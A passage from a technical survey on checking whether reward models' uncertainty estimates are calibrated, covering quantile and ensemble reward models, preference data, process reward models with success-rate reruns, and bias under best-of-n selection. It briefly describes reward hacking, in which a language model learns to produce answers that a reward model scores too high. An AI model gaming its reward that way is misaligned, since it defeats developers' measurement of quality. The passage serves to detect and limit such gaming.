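A few large errors can inflate these ratios, but the samples appear far too similar to one another under every method. On lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the new reward made this problem worse than fine-tuning did. Rank counts support the same conclusion for one of the code data sets. If 12 samples are calibrated, the true value should fall between the smallest and largest samples about 85% of the time (11/13). It did so 53.6% of the time with the new reward and 37.7% with the squared-error reward.

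Calibration generally improved without the distributions getting wider. Compared with fine-tuning, the new reward reduced the spread of the samples on three data sets, left it about the same on one and increased it on one. It also improved the mean CRPS on four of the five. The exception was a data set on how long small programs take to run on graphics chips, where the CRPS was 0.339 with the new reward and 0.307 with fine-tuning. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult cases and note that the order reverses if they leave out the worst 2%. But an overconfident system is expected to do badly on a few cases, so leaving them out hides the fault that the score should penalise.

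## Checking the uncertainty of reward models

Requests for advice or for a film review have no true answer to train on. Developers therefore train a **reward model** to predict how good people would find an answer, and use its scores to train another language model or to choose among that model's answers. Both uses favour answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. A language model can learn to produce such answers during training, a problem researchers call reward hacking. If the reward model also gave an uncertainty estimate for each score, developers could give doubtful scores less weight, but this helps only if the estimates match the errors.

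### How a reward model states a distribution

Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 over 2) = L(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and L(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number r.

A reward model's single score can be replaced with a distribution in several ways. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a second output, so that the model gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict several quantiles. For a rating y and a predicted τ quantile q, the training penalty is τ(y − q) if y is higher than q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is lower. The average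 penalty is smallest when q is the true τ quantile.

A third option is to train several reward models separately and treat their scores as samples. Such ensembles are usually small. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%.

Hahami and colleagues also derive how training could use the distribution. Training usually maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. To be cautious, the developer can imagine an adversary who changes the reward distribution for the worse but pays a similar cost for moving it. The reward to use in training is then

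−β ln E[e^(−r/β)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). With μ = 2, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward falls from 2 to 1. If the reward model's standard deviation were half the correct value, the deduction would be only 0.25. In general, an unbiased model with a pull width of k makes the deduction too small by a factor of k², which is why Hahami and colleagues call calibration a prerequisite.

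The shape of the distribution matters too. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. With β = 0.1, the general formula gives −0.84, but the normal formula gives −2.6, far below any member's score.

### Human ratings as outcomes

The most direct outcome to check against is a person's rating of an answer outside the training data. If the reward model outputs a distribution for that rating, the auditor can compute PIT values as usual, using the randomised version for whole-number ratings.

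The auditor must know whether a reward model's distribution describes one person's rating or the average over all raters. Suppose individual ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 1, and the model's estimate of the average rating is typically off by 0.3. The right standard deviation for a single rating is then √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04. A model that correctly gives a standard deviation of 0.3 for the average rating would have a pull width of about 3.5 if the auditor checked it against single ratings.

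Single ratings are also a weak check on errors in the model's predicted average. If those errors doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while the stated uncertainty stayed at 1.04, the pull width would rise only to 1.12, which takes about 320 answers to detect. The pull width would also be 1.12 if the errors stayed at 0.3 but the model's estimate of the disagreement among raters were about 11% too low.

An auditor can separate these causes by collecting two independent ratings per answer. The auditor subtracts the stated mean from both ratings and multiplies the two differences. The raters' personal deviations are independent, so they cancel out on average. The mean product therefore estimates the squared error in the stated mean, which is 0.09 here. The typical difference between the two ratings measures how much raters disagree.

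Pan and colleagues used ratings from three public data sets: helpfulness in HelpSteer, an overall score in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They set aside 20% of the training data to adjust their model's 90% intervals by a conformal method. The model's quantiles divide the rating scale into cells of equal probability. For each set-aside answer, the method tries the narrowest single cell, then the narrowest block of two neighbouring cells, and so on until the block contains the rating. It then builds the interval for every new answer from the number of cells that was enough for 90% of the set-aside answers. These intervals have the usual conformal guarantee of at least 90% coverage on average.

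The main results give the error of the point estimates on the half of the test answers with the lowest stated uncertainty. The table compares this with the error of a model without uncertainty estimates on a random half. The main results don't include the coverage that the intervals achieved.

| Data set | Mean squared error, random half | Mean squared error, most certain half |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.387 |
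| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.013 |

The stated uncertainties evidently help pick out answers that the model scores accurately. But multiplying every interval width by ten would leave the selected half and its error unchanged, so these figures measure only how well the model ranks its uncertainties, not whether they are the right size.

The size matters in the method's second step, which uses the widths in training. The language model writes a group of answers to one request, and training encourages those that score above the group's average. Pan and colleagues multiply each answer's influence by

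signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the width of that answer's interval. They obtain the noise standard deviation by dividing the full width of the interval by 1.645. A normal distribution's 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so even a perfectly calibrated interval yields a noise standard deviation twice as large as it should be.

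The width also includes disagreement among raters. If people disagree about an answer, the formula reduces that answer's influence as if its score were unreliable, even when the model predicts their average opinion exactly.

### Choices between two answers

Preference data contain far more choices than ratings, and a choice is only a yes/no outcome. In the model by Sun and colleagues, the probability that people prefer answer 1 is the average of L(z), where z is normally distributed with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The stated means and standard deviations affect the outcome only through this probability.

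Very different reward distributions can therefore give the same prediction. If two rewards are known to differ by exactly 1, people prefer the better answer 73% of the time. If the means differ by 2 and each reward has a standard deviation of 1.9, the probability is also 73%. An auditor who sees one choice per pair can check whether people prefer the predicted answer in 73% of such pairs, but can't tell which distribution is right. The auditor also can't compute a pull for the reward itself, because nobody observes the reward.

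An auditor can learn more from several choices on the same pair than from one. If the rewards differ by exactly 1, two raters choosing independently agree 61% of the time. If the difference is a fixed but unknown value drawn from the wider distribution, it is often large, and two raters agree about 80% of the time. With around 50 such pairs, an auditor could usually distinguish the two cases. This assumes that raters share the same underlying rewards. If each rater's rewards were drawn separately from the wider distribution, two raters would agree only 61% of the time in both cases.

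Sun and colleagues found that the stated standard deviation is a poor measure of uncertainty by itself, because its meaning depends on the distance between the means. They instead used the overlap between the reward distributions of different answers. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the overlap rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell again, as it should. This shows that the overlap responds to contradictory labels, but it doesn't test whether the amount of overlap is right.

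A similar ambiguity arises when raters differ in reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the reward difference by a factor that depends on the rater's background. Doubling every rater's factor and halving every reward would leave all choice probabilities unchanged, so the paper fixes part of the factor in advance to make the rewards identifiable.

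Liu and colleagues then derive confidence intervals for the expected reward. They could check these intervals only in simulations, where they had chosen the true rewards. With 200 to 600 simulated choices, the 95% intervals contained the true reward 91.7% to 95.3% of the time. This supports their mathematics but doesn't show that the intervals would be right for real people, because the simulated raters followed the assumed model exactly.

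Auditors without access to the rewards can still check the choice probabilities. Thies, Bengs and colleagues did this in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) with RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They converted each model's four scores to probabilities that add up to 1, pooled the probabilities for all answers and computed the expected calibration error with ten bins. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in those for mathematics and following precise instructions.

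Some of this correlation may come from the measure itself. If a model always gives its favourite answer a probability near 1 and the other three a probability near 0, and its favourite is right with frequency a, the favourites contribute (1 − a)/4 to the calibration error. The other answers together contribute the same amount. The total is (1 − a)/2, so the calibration error of such a model depends only on its accuracy. A model that gives every answer 25% has a calibration error of zero, even though its probabilities are useless for choosing between answers.

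Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same. If the probabilities are proportional to eˢ, where s is the score, then four answers with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1 give the first a probability of 48%. Doubling all the scores raises this to 71% without changing the ranking. Thies and colleagues had to leave out two models that output quantiles, because quantiles don't translate into such probabilities, so the benchmark doesn't test the reward distributions that this section is about.

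### Success rates over a few reruns

A **process reward model** scores each step of a solution, usually to a math problem. Developers often read the score as the probability that a language model continuing from that step will reach the correct answer. An auditor can check this without human raters by having the language model continue from the same step several times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer.

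*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) used eight such reruns per step. The observed success rate is therefore always a multiple of 1/8, and it differs from the true probability by chance. A forecast of the true probability must be adjusted for both effects before an auditor can check it against the observed rate.

Suppose that the reward model states a beta distribution with parameters a and b for the true probability p. The number of successes in n reruns then follows a **beta-binomial distribution**:

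P(k successes) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b),

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k reruns out of n, and B is the beta function. With a = 8 and b = 2, the forecast for p has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The table shows what should happen with eight reruns if this forecast is correct.

| Successes | Probability | Correct range of u | u if the auditor treats the rate as p |
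|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 4.3% | 0–0.04 | below 0.01 |
| 4 | 6.8% | 0.04–0.11 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 13.0% | 0.11–0.24 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 21.2% | 0.24–0.45 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 28.2% | 0.45–0.74 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 26.5% | 0.74–1 | 1.00 |

The auditor should draw u at random from the range in the third column. An auditor who instead compared the success rate with the beta distribution would find that its 90% interval, from 0.57 to 0.96, contains only 62% of the outcomes. Rates of 4/8 and 8/8 both fall outside. The pull width would be

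√(1 + (a + b)/n) = √(1 + 10/8) = 1.5,

although the forecast is perfect. With 100 reruns it would be 1.05.

With only one rerun per step, the auditor can't test the stated spread, because the forecast above and a forecast of exactly 0.8 both predict success 80% of the time. The same problem arises with a single choice between two answers.

The noise also affects quantile models trained on success rates. The 10% quantile of p in the example is 0.63, but the 10% quantile of the rate over eight reruns is 0.5. A model trained on such rates would predict 0.5, even with unlimited data. If p is 0.05, eight reruns produce no successes 66% of the time, so the model would learn a median of zero.

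### What the checks of process reward models found

Park and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model at the time, predicted the success rates of solutions written by six language models. The solutions were to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and to the 60 problems from the harder 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The reward model was far too optimistic, especially on AIME. Overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of its mean squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME.

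To correct this, they used data from 500 other problems to adjust the reward model to output the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The table gives the calibration error before and after.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
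| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The original reward model overestimates partly because it gets no information about which language model will continue the solution, so it can't lower its score for a weak one. Simpler corrections that apply one recalibration map to every score performed worse on AIME. The smallest number in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so a forecast near zero is nearly right. The AIME results also come from only 60 problems, regardless of how many steps and reruns each one provides.

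The table tests only the median, but Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this is 7 attempts if p = 0.5 and 44 if p = 0.1. A reward model that states 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 leads to 7 attempts, which succeed only 52% of the time.

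The original reward model did even worse in practice. On MATH500, it allowed an average of 1.04 attempts out of a possible 64, so it must have estimated a chance of success of at least 99% on almost every problem. Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of these problems with one attempt and 48% with the best-scored of 64. With the corrected 10% quantile, it solved 46% using 64% of the attempts. This is indirect evidence that the lower quantile is useful, but it doesn't show that 10% of the true probabilities lie below it.

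*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces the three quantiles with a complete quantile function. It uses conditional optimal transport, which learns the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, given the reward model's internal representation of the solution. For distributions of a single number, the most efficient map never reverses the order of two points. The paper builds the map as the slope of a convex function. That slope can't decrease, so the quantiles can't cross.

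A full distribution over p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is useful for setting the number of attempts. Suppose that p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the goal is a 99% chance of at least one success. Using the mean of 0.5 gives 7 attempts, but their actual chance of producing a success is 76%. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of success over the whole distribution, which gives 38 attempts here.

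With the Qwen reward model, their correction lowered the calibration error on AIME by 52% on average, compared with 25% for a version of quantile regression. But large errors remained. For solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, the error fell from 0.77 to 0.42, and most of the remaining error came from overestimates. Park and colleagues found different starting errors for the same models, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The AIME results are more informative than the MATH results because the MATH problems include some that were used for training.

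The comparison with quantile regression is not quite even, because Ma and colleagues used the mean of their own distributions and the median of the competing ones, and the mean has an advantage under squared error if the distributions are skewed. The average quantile penalty over 11 levels is a fairer comparison, and it was lower for their method in five of six cases on AIME. But with ReasonEval-7B, another process reward model, the method made the estimates worse, raising the mean squared error for Qwen-2.5-7B's solutions to the MATH problems from 0.143 to 0.216.

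Ma and colleagues come closest to a PIT check. During training, they compute the share of success rates at or below each stated quantile, and they keep the version of the model whose curve is closest to the diagonal. That curve is the calibration curve of the PIT values, but they don't report it among their results. The calculation also doesn't correct for ties. If 66% of the success rates are zero, at least 66% lie at or below every stated quantile, so even a perfect forecaster's curve can't follow the diagonal.

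None of the studies in this section presents a PIT histogram or a pull distribution among its main results, though other studies may have checked a language reward model this way. Park and colleagues plot the errors of process reward models but do not divide them by a stated uncertainty to get pulls.

### The best of 16 answers

Even a perfect result on a random sample of answers would not be enough. Suppose the true rewards r follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score is r plus independent standard normal noise. The model's estimate of its error's standard deviation is 1, which is correct. Over all answers, the pulls equal the noise, so they have a mean of 0 and a width of 1, and the PIT histogram is flat.

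Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 16 standard normal values is 1.77 on average, so the winning score averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. Reward and noise have the same variance, so each accounts for half of any score on average. The winning answers therefore have a mean true reward of 1.25 and a mean pull of 1.25.

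| | All answers | Best-scored of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pull | 0 | 1.25 |
| Pull width | 1 | 0.80 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 69% |
| Share of PIT values in the lowest of ten bins | 10% | 48% |

An auditor who looked only at the pull width of the winners would think the model was too cautious. With 100 answers to choose from, the mean pull would be 1.77.

The model wrongly treats its score as the expected reward. Given a score s, the true reward follows a normal distribution with mean s/2 and variance 1/2. If the model stated that distribution, selecting answers by score would not harm calibration, because the distribution would be correct at every score. Both versions of the model pass a check on all answers together. Grouping the answers by score would distinguish them, since the first version has a mean pull of 1 among answers that score about 2. But a random sample contains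 few answers that score as high as the selected ones.

Choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound doesn't solve the problem here. All the answers have the same stated error, so subtracting a multiple of it doesn't change which answer ranks first. Liu and colleagues tried this rule on real answers, whose stated errors differ, and scored the results with a second reward model. The rule improved the scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by up to 3.3%.

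The same experiment suggests that real errors can be worse than those in the example, where more candidates always give a better winner. With the ordinary rule, the judge's average score rose from 253 with 20 candidates to 295 with 40, but fell to 244 with 128. The decline is only suggestive, because Liu and colleagues report no standard errors for these figures and the judge has errors of its own.

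Training can move answers further from the reward model's calibration data than selection can, because the language model learns to write answers unlike any in that data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals may become unreliable for this reason. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a penalty for uncertainty allowed longer training before the answers got worse, but they still got worse eventually.

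An audit must therefore include the answers that selection or training favours. The auditor can collect the winners at each number of candidates the developer intends to use, along with answers from several stages of training, and have people rate them. These ratings must be new, because the reward model's errors may already reflect noise in the ratings used to train it. A small sample is enough to find a fault as large as the one in the example. If each rating adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the auditor should divide the difference between the predicted reward and the rating by √2 instead of 1, which lowers the mean pull of the winners from 1.25 to 0.88. About ten winners, each from a different request, would then give an 80% chance of detecting the bias.
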